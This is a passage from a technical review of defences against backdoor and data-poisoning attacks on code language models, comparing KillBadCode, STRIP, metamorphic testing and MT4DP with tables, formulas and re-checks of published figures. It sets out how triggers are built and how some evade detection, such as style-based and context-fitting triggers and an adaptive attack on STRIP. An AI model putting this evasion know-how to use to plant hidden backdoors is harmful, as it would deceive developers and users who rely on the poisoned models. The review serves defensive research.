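| BadCode, one fragment | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| BadCode, five fragments | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Varied dead code | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
| Renamed variables | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |
| Training samples | 21,854 | 90,102 | 251,820 | 46,680 |
| Running time | 20 min | 21 min | 43 min | 5 min |

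These rates average 6.8%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.30%. The precision figures are also too favourable. For BadCode with one fragment in code search, Sun and colleagues report 99% precision, which fits a test set where half the snippets contain the trigger. At the 1% poisoning rate of their training data, the same recall and false positive rate give 48% precision, so KillBadCode would discard about 2,800 clean functions along with 2,500 poisoned ones. For renamed variables, it would discard about 50,000 clean functions.

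Losing that much data did little harm to the models. In code search, the mean reciprocal rank stayed at about 0.80. The average normalized rank of triggered snippets went from 5.03% to 55.34%, slightly worse for the attacker than in a clean model.

The attack on code repair makes the model output a particular malicious program, which a clean model never did. After KillBadCode cleaned data poisoned with the five-fragment version of BadCode, a model trained on that data still output the program 15% of the time. Some poisoned samples therefore probably survived, which is hard to reconcile with perfect recall.

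Even so, KillBadCode has large practical advantages over feature-based detection. Activation clustering and spectral signatures each took more than seven and a half hours on the code search data, including nearly seven to train the model whose features they inspect. KillBadCode took 43 minutes and needed no such model. It also lists the suspected tokens and the samples that contain them, so a person can check a list of ten tokens before deleting anything.

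KillBadCode's performance depends on some of its settings, including the tokenizer. When Sun and colleagues split the code into tokens with CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's, average recall on defect detection fell from 100% to 8.37%. They attribute the drop to CodeBERT's coarser tokens, which can hide a short trigger inside a longer token. KillBadCode also misses triggers in comments because it scans only code.

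### The journal version

*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) renames the method DetBadCode and adds two checks so that it deletes fewer clean samples. The first compares how often each suspected token appears under each label and removes evenly spread tokens from the list of suspects, because a real trigger should appear mostly with the attacker's chosen label. The second analyses the code without running it and keeps a sample if removing the suspected token would break the code or change the meaning of a name.

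Yuan and colleagues tested the new version on the three triggers that had caused the most false alarms, and recall stayed at 100%. For varied dead code in defect detection, the false positive rate fell from 14.88% to 2.04%. For renamed variables in code search, it fell only from 20.31% to 14.02%. The label comparison contributed more than the code analysis. Code search has no class labels to compare, which may explain the smaller gain. Running time for defect detection rose by a quarter, to 25 minutes.

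The journal version also reports that recall fell from 100% to 0.11% when 0.5% of the supposedly clean code contained the trigger (ten snippets in a set of 2,000), because the 4-gram model had learned the trigger as normal. Yuan and colleagues suggest taking the clean code from well-vetted datasets, training separate models on different parts of it, and checking whether they produce the same suspects.

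### Triggers that read as ordinary code

An attacker could try to avoid detection by choosing a common token as the trigger. Sun and colleagues tried "get", which appears in 61% of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. The trigger looked natural, but the attack failed. Its average normalized rank was 52.14%, compared with 4.71% for a rare fragment. A token this common in clean data can't become a reliable sign of the attacker's output. This is the best argument for naturalness-based detection, because it suggests that any trigger rare enough to work will also stand out.

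A pattern can be rare without containing a rare token, contrary to what the argument assumes. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this using coding styles as triggers. The attack rewrites a common construction as a less common equivalent, such as a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, and every token in the result is ordinary. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time in CodeBERT on each of four tasks. The attack weakened when the style was common in clean data, so the trigger still has to be rare, but its rarity is in the structure of the code.

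Existing detectors mostly missed these triggers. Ye and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer methods, BadActs and DAN. The four methods detected an average of 18% of the poisoned examples in CodeT5 and 21% in StarCoder, compared with 52% to 66% for inserted dead code and altered names. People also struggled to spot the style triggers. Two groups of ten participants reached F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.48 on them, compared with 0.84 and 0.92 on dead code.

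All four detectors inspect internal features, and Ye and colleagues did not test ONION or KillBadCode. The case against naturalness-based detection is therefore less direct, but still strong. Deleting a single token from a well-formed loop usually makes the code less natural, so the deletion test has little to detect. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that style triggers could substantially weaken their method, and they leave the problem open.

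Tests with triggers that fit their context support the same conclusion. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, recall stayed near 95% when the attacker chose the most natural-looking option from a short list of fragments. But *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that KillBadCode caught nearly all dead-code triggers but only 18% to 29% of triggers that fit the surrounding code more closely.

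*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on clean data can learn "natural" backdoors from accidental links between tokens and labels. KillBadCode did not consistently reduce these backdoors.

Ye and colleagues tried two ways to disrupt style triggers without detecting them. One was to rewrite all the training code in a uniform style. This cut the attack's success from 89% to 7% when the imposed style replaced the trigger with another form of the same construction. Success didn't change when the imposed style standardised something else, and it rose to 99% when the imposed style was the trigger itself. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't predict which of these will happen.

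The other was to have language models rewrite the code. Across ten models, this disrupted 48% to 77% of the style triggers, compared with 78% to 100% of the inserted ones. Ye and colleagues consider rewriting too slow and expensive for datasets of millions of samples.

Ye and colleagues propose three future defences: training models to ignore differences in style, tracking who contributed each piece of code, and measuring which styles are normal in a dataset so that unusual concentrations stand out. The last proposal extends naturalness-based detection from tokens to the structure of code. It would have to cope with the many rare but legitimate styles in public code, which they say make such patterns hard for defenders to use.

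## The case for testing what the output depends on

A trigger can consist of ordinary tokens and leave a model's features looking normal, but it is useless to an attacker unless it changes the output. A behavioural test measures that effect by altering part of an input in a controlled way and observing how the output responds. A clean model's output depends on the meaning of the input, whereas a triggered backdoor makes the output depend on the planted pattern, whatever the pattern looks like.

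### Two opposite tests

Suppose an attacker has trained a film review classifier to label any review negative if it contains "cf". A defender can test the review "A warm, funny cf film" in two ways. A content-changing test keeps "cf" but replaces "warm, funny" with "dull, lifeless". A clean model's label changes from positive to negative, but the backdoored model's label is negative both times. A meaning-preserving test deletes "cf" and keeps the opinion. The clean model's label stays positive, while the backdoored model's label changes from negative to positive.

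| Test | What changes | What stays | Clean case | Poisoned case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-changing | The rest of the content | The suspected trigger | Output changes | Output stays the same |
| Meaning-preserving | The suspected trigger | The meaning | Output stays the same | Output changes |

Both tests need a distance *d* between two outputs. For a classifier, it could be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For a search engine, it could be the number of places that a result moves. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for the input *x*, and let *x̃*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x̃*<sub>*N*</sub> be versions of *x* with different content. The content-changing test flags *x* if

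$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x}_n)\big) < \theta_{\text{content}}$$

Let *x′* be a version with the same meaning but without the suspected trigger. The meaning-preserving test flags *x* if

$$d\big(f(x), f(x')\big) > \theta_{\text{meaning}}$$

The content-changing test averages over many versions because a single change can leave a clean model's output the same by chance. For example, reviews of two very different films may both be positive. Defenders can set both thresholds by making the same kinds of changes to inputs they know are clean.

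A content-changing test doesn't require knowing where the trigger is, provided the trigger survives the change. A meaning-preserving test is harder because it has to disturb the trigger without changing the meaning. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) repaint one region of an image at a time and check whether the label changes. Repainting the main object also changes the label, so their method skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image. With this filter, the method cut the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 4%.

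*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines both tests for AI agents that operate a phone or computer. These agents receive a screenshot and an instruction, and return an action such as a click. The method replaces the instruction with up to four others, each naming a different visible element, and separately blurs up to four regions of the screen. The action depends on the instruction in a clean step, but in a triggered step it depends on a region that the instruction never mentions.

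Kou and colleagues also proved that the two tests should give opposite results. Suppose that while the trigger is on the screen, the agent takes the attacker's action with a probability of at least 1 − ε under every instruction. Suppose also that blurring the trigger lowers this probability to at most *q*. The resulting falls in the action's log-probability then satisfy

$$\text{fall from a new instruction} \le \log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{fall from blurring} \ge \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{q}$$

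With ε = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, a new instruction lowers the log-probability by at most 0.01, and blurring the trigger lowers it by at least 2.99. This gap is wider for more reliable backdoors. To narrow it, an attacker must make the backdoor less reliable or restrict the conditions under which it works. The main argument for behavioural tests is that evading feature-based or naturalness-based detection does not necessarily require either change.

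### Testing without a known right answer

Testing a program requires a way to decide whether its output is correct. Software testers call this an oracle, and the lack of a practical one is the oracle problem. Code search has this problem because nobody can write down the correct ranking of a million snippets for every query, and a flawed function that reads files looks like a reasonable answer to a query about reading files.

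*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking a program by comparing its outputs for related inputs. In one example, a program finds the shortest route through a network. The answer is hard to verify in a large network, but the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A if every road runs both ways. The faulty program in the example replaces a distance it has already found with the distance of a newer route, even when that route is longer.

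An example with three invented towns shows how the check exposes this fault. The road from A to B is 1 km long, the road from B to C is 6 km, and the road from A to C is 5 km. Starting from A, the program first records 5 km for C, then finds the route through B and overwrites the 5 with a 7. Starting from C, it reaches A directly and returns 5. The two answers should match, so the tester knows one is wrong without knowing the right distance.

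The rule about the two distances is a metamorphic relation. In general, such a relation has the form

$$r_{\text{in}}(x, x') \Rightarrow r_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where *x* is the source input and *x′* is the follow-up input that the tester derives from it. If the inputs stand in the relation *r*<sub>in</sub>, the outputs must stand in the relation *r*<sub>out</sub>. *r*<sub>out</sub> can require the outputs to match. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment of a text. It can also require a difference: if a sentence states that one company bought another, swapping the names should reverse the relation that a model extracts.

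Chen, Cheung and Yiu intended their method for released software as well, where nobody routinely checks the outputs. That use suits backdoor detection because any real user's input can serve as the source input.

Passing such a test does not prove a program correct. A route finder that returned zero for every journey would satisfy the relation about distances. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A backdoored model likewise passes every test that does not affect its backdoor.

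Failing the test is also weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4 and two other language models, based on 36 relations. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations. Terragni's group checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In other cases, the change to the input had altered its meaning, or both outputs were acceptable. These were ordinary public models, so there is no reason to attribute even the real faults to backdoors. A detector that raises an alarm at any change in the output is therefore too strict, and it must allow for how much a clean model's output normally changes.

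### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced the content-changing test for backdoors in *STRIP*. They reasoned that an ordinary image trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any image, so it should still work after the defender blends the image with another one.

In their main example, they put a small square in the bottom right corner of 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and labelled all 600 as 7. The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then took a clean 8 and blended it in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The model's predictions varied across these blends, but when the 8 had the square in its corner, the model classified all four as 7.

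STRIP blends each incoming image with *N* randomly chosen clean images, usually 100, and runs the blends through the model. If *p<sub>n,i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for blend *n*, and there are *M* classes, the image's score is the average entropy of these predictions:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. If the model assigns a blend a 97% probability of being an 8 and a 3% probability of being a 3, the entropy is 0.19. With 99.9% for a 7 and 0.1% for a 1, the entropy is 0.01. STRIP flags an image if the average entropy of its blends is below a threshold.

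Gao and colleagues describe this score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula doesn't compare predictions across blends. If the model gave the first blend a 100% probability of being a 5 and the second a 100% probability of being a 3, the score would be zero even though the prediction had changed. STRIP works because the model usually spreads its probability across several classes when it is given a blend of two clean images. STRIP therefore approximates the content-changing test, and it requires the model's probabilities as well as its labels.

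The defender has no triggered images for calibrating the threshold, so STRIP uses clean ones. It assumes their scores are normally distributed and sets the threshold so that 1% of them should fall below it. For the digits, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, which put the threshold at 0.026, about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. Gao and colleagues call this 1% the false rejection rate, another name for the false positive rate. Their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that STRIP misses.

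| Images | Trigger | Mean score of clean images | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Digits | Heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Large | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues state that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept false acceptance below 1%, but the square trigger is an exception in their results. Allowing a false rejection rate of 3% reduced the misses for the square to 0.75%. Each test used 2,000 triggered images, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. The false acceptance rate may also overstate the harm, because in a test with a smaller network, most of the triggered images that STRIP let through no longer fooled the model.

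### Triggers that depend on their surroundings

STRIP worked well when the trigger's appearance changed. It missed 0.1% of triggered photographs when the trigger was 90% transparent, and none when the trigger was a faint cartoon cat covering the whole picture. It was also nearly perfect on a model with ten different triggers, whether they all led to the same class or each led to a different one.

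However, the test was not effective against a trigger that worked only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model to classify pictures from seven classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, as horses if the trigger was present. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of those pictures, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a picture of a cat that contains the trigger with a picture of a ship can presumably stop such a backdoor from working, so the prediction becomes uncertain, as it would for a clean image. The scores of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, but the defender would need some triggered images to choose a useful threshold. Abbasi and colleagues note that triggers generated separately for each image can also evade this kind of test.

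Code search backdoors also depend on a target word in the query, so a test that replaced the whole query would usually remove that word and the effect being measured. A content-changing test would have to keep the suspected word and vary the rest, to see whether a snippet ranks highly for all of "open a file", "delete a file" and "compress a file". For MT4DP, Chen and colleagues chose the meaning-preserving test, which replaces the suspected word and keeps the rest of the query.

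Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. They blended each poisoned training image with ten others and gave the blends random labels, which trained the model to make uncertain predictions on blended images that contained the trigger. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the scores of clean and triggered images now overlapped. But the training also made the predictions uncertain for blends of clean images, whose scores were all above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A score of about 1 is normal for these photographs. A defender who saw such scores would know something was wrong with the model, but not which inputs contained the trigger.

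This defence depends on the attacker being careless about the labels. An attacker who chose at random between only two labels would push the scores of triggered blends towards 1, which is close to normal. Gao and colleagues did not test this. *TED++* (2025) describes STRIP as vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

### How the approach has developed

In 2026, researchers use STRIP mainly as a baseline, though it still works on simple triggers. When Kou and colleagues tried it on their screen-operating agents, it caught 93.7% of the steps in which a fixed icon in the corner had triggered the backdoor, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to time-series forecasting models, which output numbers instead of classes, by replacing entropy with the variance of the forecasts.

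Some later methods change the model instead of the input. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, made random changes to a language model and measured how much its predictions moved. Predictions moved less for triggered texts than for clean ones, for much the same reason that blending has little effect on predictions for triggered images. The method caught at least 89% of texts with character, word or sentence triggers on each of three datasets, and about 70% and 76% of texts with writing-style triggers on two datasets. IBD-PSC, a 2024 detector for images, rescales some of the model's internal layers on the same principle, and *TED++* counts it among the most effective defences.

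*RPP* (2026) compares these detectors on datasets with equal and unequal class sizes. With equal classes, STRIP caught an average of 57% of poisoned samples across ten tests and IBD-PSC caught 91%. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the averages fell to 10% and 43%. A model trained on very unequal classes probably favours the largest class when its confidence is low. Its predictions for clean inputs then also stay the same when the content changes, which makes triggered inputs harder to tell apart from clean ones.

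The best evidence for using both tests together comes from audio. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines seven backdoors in a model that recognises speakers by their voices. The content-changing test mixes a recording with other people's speech and counts how often the predicted speaker changes. The meaning-preserving test applies 11 distortions, such as noise, echo and changes of speed, that should not change the speaker's identity. They affect the whole recording, so the defender doesn't have to locate the trigger. The table gives AUROC for three of the triggers.

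| Method | Sine tone | Emotional tone of voice | Echo of a particular room |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Content-changing test only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Meaning-preserving test only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both tests | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A sine tone remains audible when another voice is mixed in, so the model keeps giving the attacker's answer. An emotional tone or a room's echo does not survive mixing well, and the content-changing test alone is little better than guessing at detecting these triggers. But mild distortion often disrupts them, and the model then returns to the correct speaker. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade both tests, because a trigger strong enough to withstand distortion would also tend to dominate a mixture. They have not tested this against an attacker who knows the method.

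Their results also show that a test can fail when it makes the wrong assumption about clean inputs. TeCo, an older detector designed for images, flags inputs whose predictions respond inconsistently to different kinds of corruption. It had an AUROC of 0.05 on the room-echo trigger, which means it almost always ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues explain that its corruptions disturbed clean speech more than they disturbed the triggers.

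### An intervention instead of a scan

Feature-based detection only observes a model, while a behavioural test intervenes, even when both use the model's internal state. Kou and colleagues measured how their changes affected the agent's internal state, which is more sensitive than its final action, but they still had to intervene to see what controlled that state.

The experiments compare the approaches on the same models. In one attack, a fixed icon made the agent click in a fixed place. In another, the icon appeared at a random position and the agent clicked on the icon itself. Both backdoors worked at least 98% of the time. A search for outliers among the agent's internal states caught the first attack but failed on the second at a false positive rate of 1%, because the triggered states were close to clean ones. Changing the instruction exposed the second attack, because the change moved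 the agent's state much less than it would have in a clean step.

The internal states were still useful as a first filter. When Kou and colleagues relaxed the outlier search to a false positive rate of about 5%, it passed at least 98% of triggered steps to the behavioural tests. They also found that the model reacted more strongly to both kinds of change on unusual but clean screens, so they compared each step with clean steps whose states were equally unusual. In this case, feature-based detection was too imprecise to use alone, but it reduced the number of steps that needed behavioural tests and made those tests more accurate.

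Feature-based detection needs a wide gap between poisoned and clean examples, but nobody has to judge what the examples mean. A behavioural test requires that judgement, because someone has to decide which changes preserve the meaning. It also assumes that the backdoor is active during the test. STRIP can't detect the backdoor if none of the inputs contains the trigger, whereas a scan of the training data can find poisoned examples before anyone uses the model.

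An outlier alarm means only that the model represents an example unusually, which may just reflect a rare topic. A failed behavioural test is evidence that one part of the input controls the output, or that the rest controls it too little. Such dependence is closer to what defines a backdoor, but the test does not show that anyone planted it. Kou and colleagues note that a clean agent will also follow a misleading pop-up on its screen, so they included tests with a clean agent and unfamiliar pop-ups to separate this ordinary susceptibility from a backdoor.

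## Changing the suspected query word: the MT4DP method

MT4DP applies the meaning-preserving test to one word of a search query. It assumes that "read a file into a string" and "read a document into a string" are requests for the same code, so a clean model should rank snippets in much the same order for both. Chen and colleagues call this expected consistency between queries with the same meaning a metamorphic relation. If "file" is the target word of a backdoor, only the original query activates it, and snippets with the trigger should rank lower for the changed query.

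Consistent results need not be identical, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and replacing a word changes a clean model's ranking too. MT4DP therefore measures how much the ranking changes, which in a preliminary experiment was more for a poisoned model than for a clean one. The method has six steps:

1. Count the words in all queries and treat the ten most frequent as suspects.
2. For each source query that contains a suspect, write two follow-up queries. One has a rare synonym in place of the suspect, and the other has a mask token, the placeholder that some language models use for a missing word.
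3. Search with the source query and keep the top 50 snippets.
4. Rank these 50 snippets again by their similarity to each follow-up query.
5. Score each snippet by how much its rank and similarity changed, and average the scores over the 50 snippets.
6. Flag the source query if its average is at or above the mean for all queries.

### The ten suspects

In the Python part of CodeSearchNet, the ten most frequent words are "param" (33,102 occurrences), "given", "list", "file", "return", "data", "object", "string", "value" and "function" (20,568). Chen and colleagues expect the target word to be on such a list because attackers prefer words that users often type. According to Sun and colleagues, a frequent word also gives an attacker enough training pairs to poison. The word "file" appears in about 6% of the descriptions, or some 25,000 training pairs, while a word that appeared in one description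 in 10,000 would supply about 40.

Sun and colleagues also tried choosing target words by sorting the words into clusters and taking the most frequent words from each. This gave mostly the same words as their list of the most frequent words, with a 75% overlap. But their lists had 20 words, twice as many as MT4DP's, and the target word in their main example was "URI", which MT4DP would not test.

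The descriptions are also an imperfect guide to what users type. "Param" probably comes first because Python programmers use it as a tag in their documentation, and few people would type it into a search box.

### Why the replacements are rare words

The replacement word could itself be a target word. Both queries would then activate a backdoor, the ranking might hardly change, and MT4DP would mistake a poisoned query for a clean one. A rare replacement makes this unlikely because attackers avoid rare target words.

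To choose a synonym, Chen and colleagues start with 20 infrequent words similar in meaning to the suspected word. They encode each one with the search model under test and take the one whose vector is closest to the suspected word's. Their examples replace "param" with "argument", "file" with "document" and "function" with "method". "Method" is a common word in programming, so the replacements are rare only compared with the suspected words.

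Choosing the closest vector limits how much a clean model's ranking changes, but it may weaken the test. In a poisoned model, the vector for "file" partly reflects its link with the trigger, so the closest synonym could share some of this link. Replacing "file" with that synonym would then disturb the backdoor less.

The mask token avoids the associations a synonym would bring, and attackers are unlikely to use it as a target word. Chen and colleagues argue that models can infer a missing word from its context, so the query keeps most of its meaning. Masking suits CodeBERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pre-training, better than a recurrent network without such training. Some queries lose information that the context can't restore. If "file" is masked in "read a file into a string", the query could equally be about a web page or a database record.

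### From three rankings to one score

MT4DP reorders the original 50 results instead of searching the whole collection again. The list includes any snippet that the backdoor has lifted into the top 50, but no snippet can move more than 49 places, even if it would fall thousands in a full search.

Let *R<sub>s</sub>*(*c*) and *S<sub>s</sub>*(*c*) be the rank and similarity of snippet *c* for the source query, and let *R<sub>f</sub>*(*c*) and *S<sub>f</sub>*(*c*) be its rank and similarity for a follow-up query *f*. The change for that follow-up query is

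$$h_f(c) = |R_s(c)-R_f(c)|^{0.7} \times |S_s(c)-S_f(c)|^{0.3}$$

The exponents are the weights. Doubling the change in rank multiplies *h<sub>f</sub>* by 1.62, while doubling the change in similarity multiplies it by only 1.23. The snippet's raw score is the product of its changes for the synonym and the mask:

$$h(c) = h_{\text{synonym}}(c) \times h_{\text{mask}}(c)$$

This product favours snippets that move for both follow-up queries. If the changes in similarity are equal, a snippet that moves ten places each time scores about three times as high as one that moves 19 places for the synonym and one for the mask.

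Multiplication also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues included similarity to capture changes in meaning that are too small to alter the ranking. But if a snippet keeps its rank, the first factor is zero, so its score is zero however much its similarity changes.

The next step rescales the raw scores of all snippets for all queries to run from 0 to 1. If *h*<sub>min</sub> and *h*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest raw scores, *C<sub>q</sub>* is the list of 50 snippets for query *q*, and *Q* is the set of queries, then the query's score and the threshold are

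$$H(q) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{c \in C_q}\frac{h(c)-h_{\min}}{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} H(q)$$

MT4DP flags *q* if *H*(*q*) ≥ *t*. Chen and colleagues use the mean for *t* because they expect a fixed threshold to favour clean queries, which far outnumber poisoned ones.

The rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but MT4DP would flag the same queries using the raw averages, because rescaling shifts and stretches every query's average and the threshold in the same way. MT4DP can't test a query on its own because the threshold depends on the other queries in the batch. Some queries are always at or above the mean, so MT4DP flags queries even when the model is clean. STRIP, by contrast, sets its threshold using inputs known to be clean and can then test each new input separately.

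### A worked case

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "Get file from data dump". One result is a function that loads settings from a file and never closes it. The function also contains the logging loop used as the trigger in *You See What I Want You to See*. The table shows what happens to this snippet during the test.

| Query | Rank | Similarity | Change in rank | Change in similarity | *h<sub>f</sub>* |
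|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source query | 25 | 0.64 | | | |
| "File" replaced with "document" | 34 | 0.31 | 9 | 0.33 | 3.34 |
| "File" replaced with the mask token | 36 | 0.46 | 11 | 0.18 | 3.20 |

For the synonym, 9<sup>0.7</sup> is 4.66 and 0.33<sup>0.3</sup> is 0.72, which multiply to 3.34. For the mask, 5.36 times 0.60 gives 3.20. Multiplying 3.34 by 3.20 gives the snippet's raw score, about 10.7. After rescaling and averaging, the query scores 0.11, which is above the threshold of 0.09, so MT4DP correctly flags it as poisoned.

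However, the triggered snippet is only one of the 50 snippets in the average. Its rescaled score can't exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.02 of the query's 0.11. The other 49 snippets contribute at least 0.09, which is enough to reach the threshold without it.

The triggered snippet probably contributed much less than 0.02. A snippet that moved 40 places and changed in similarity by 0.4 for both follow-up queries would have a raw score of about 101. If this were the highest raw score in the data and the lowest were zero, the triggered snippet's rescaled score would be 0.106. It would add 0.002 to the query's score, slightly less than the average snippet on the list.

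The similarities also suggest that the whole list changed. Replacing "file" with "document" halved the triggered snippet's similarity, but the snippet fell only nine places. The 16 snippets below it must have had similarities of 0.31 or less, although all of them were in the top 50 for a query whose 25th result scored 0.64. Unless the original scores dropped steeply after 25th place, "document" matched much of the list less well than "file" did, whether or not the snippets contained the trigger. The calculation therefore does not show that the trigger caused the alarm, even though the alarm was correct.

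### How the team tested it

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 queries from the Python test set, 100 for each of the ten suspected words. They poisoned separate models for the target words "file" and "data". When the target word was "file", the 100 queries chosen for that word counted as poisoned and the other 900 as clean. The team checked that no snippet in the results contained the trigger, then added it to the 25th-ranked snippet for each poisoned query.

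In the worked case, the snippet with the trigger still ranks 25th for the source query. Either the team did not rank the list again after adding the trigger, or the trigger did not raise the snippet's rank. A successful attack would put the snippet near the top, and it could then fall much further. The test may therefore have made the backdoor harder to detect than it would be in use.

Detection was also easier because both target words are among the ten suspects, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the list misses the target word. Some labels may also be wrong. "Get file from data dump" contains two suspects, and if the team had drawn it as a "data" query, MT4DP would have replaced "data" and left "file" in place. The backdoor for "file" would then be active in all three queries, but the team would count the source query as clean.

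The team used three kinds of attack: dead code (in fixed and grammatical forms), BadCode, and constant unfolding, which replaces a constant with an equivalent expression, such as 10 with 4 + 6. Counting both forms of dead code, this made four attacks. Each was tested with two target words, giving eight tests for each of the search models CodeBERT, CodeT5 and BiRNN, a recurrent network.

The backdoors were fairly weak in the two pre-trained models. The average normalized rank of triggered snippets was 36.35% in CodeBERT and 31.73% in CodeT5, compared with 18.38% in BiRNN. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, BadCode alone had reached 11.13% on the two pre-trained models.

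### Scores on three search models

The table gives MT4DP's F1 scores as percentages. Each is the average of ten runs.

| Trigger and target word | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | BiRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code, "file" | 28.64 | 19.13 | 46.88 |
| Fixed dead code, "data" | 24.18 | 17.95 | 48.68 |
| Grammatical dead code, "file" | 32.66 | 17.39 | 49.55 |
| Grammatical dead code, "data" | 17.73 | 18.60 | 45.97 |
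| BadCode, "file" | 32.60 | 23.34 | 35.81 |
| BadCode, "data" | 25.93 | 29.46 | 12.58 |
| Constant unfolding, "file" | 32.68 | 23.53 | 34.08 |
| Constant unfolding, "data" | 24.10 | 21.84 | 40.68 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that MT4DP works better on models that are easier to poison. BiRNN fits this pattern, with the strongest backdoors and the highest scores in seven of the eight tests. The pre-trained models do not, because CodeT5 had slightly stronger backdoors than CodeBERT but a lower average MT4DP score. BiRNN is also the model developers are least likely to use.

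The team compared MT4DP with activation clustering, spectral signatures and ONION. The next table gives each method's average F1, precision and accuracy over the eight tests, in that order, as percentages. ONION doesn't use the search model, so its scores are the same in every column.

| Method | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | BiRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4.55, 2.51, 46.10 | 4.31, 2.23, 61.16 | 6.69, 3.86, 57.31 |
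| Spectral signatures | 1.76, 1.47, 48.13 | 3.53, 2.54, 86.87 | 4.79, 4.07, 90.68 |
| ONION | 9.39, 5.32, 55.86 | 9.39, 5.32, 55.86 | 9.39, 5.32, 55.86 |
| MT4DP | 27.32, 19.45, 75.18 | 21.41, 15.05, 69.13 | 39.28, 28.32, 80.45 |

MT4DP has the highest average F1 and precision on every model, although even on CodeBERT about four in five of its alarms were false. For grammatical dead code with "file" on CodeT5, the reported precision of 16.80% appears to be an error, because the F1 and accuracy imply about 11.7%. Correcting it would lower the average precision on CodeT5 to 14.4%.

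The spectral signatures method has the highest accuracy on CodeT5 and BiRNN, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is because it labels most snippets as clean.

### The gain over the best baseline

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that MT4DP improves on the best baseline by 191% in F1 and 265% in precision. Both figures compare it with ONION on CodeBERT, where average F1 rises from 9.39% to 27.32% and average precision from 5.32% to 19.45%. By the same calculation, the gains are 128% in F1 and 183% in precision on CodeT5, and 318% and 432% on BiRNN. The introduction also reports a 135% gain in accuracy, but the increase from 55.86% to 75.18% is only 35%.

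In this comparison, MT4DP flagged queries, while the baselines flagged snippets. The lists for all 1,000 queries contained only 1,719 different snippets, of which 100 (5.8%) carried the trigger. The team added the trigger to 72 more snippets before testing the baselines, to match the 10% share of poisoned queries.

ONION's scores suggest that its tests did not use this 10% share. A detector's precision *p*, F1 score *F* and accuracy *a* together determine its recall *r* and the share π of the items that are poisoned:

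$$r = \frac{pF}{2p-F}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1-a}{1-r+r(1-p)/p}$$

For MT4DP's test with fixed dead code and "file" on CodeBERT, π comes to 10.0%, as it should. For ONION, π ranges from about 4% to 8% across the eight tests and averages 5.7%, close to the share before the team added the extra triggers. A lower share of poisoned items reduces precision and F1 even if the detector works equally well.

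The same calculation shows that ONION flagged about 42% of the poisoned snippets and 43% of the clean ones, so it did no better than picking snippets at random. If 10% of the snippets were poisoned, its average precision would be about 10% and its average F1 about 16%. MT4DP would still beat ONION on CodeBERT, by about 100% in precision and 70% in F1.

### What each part contributes

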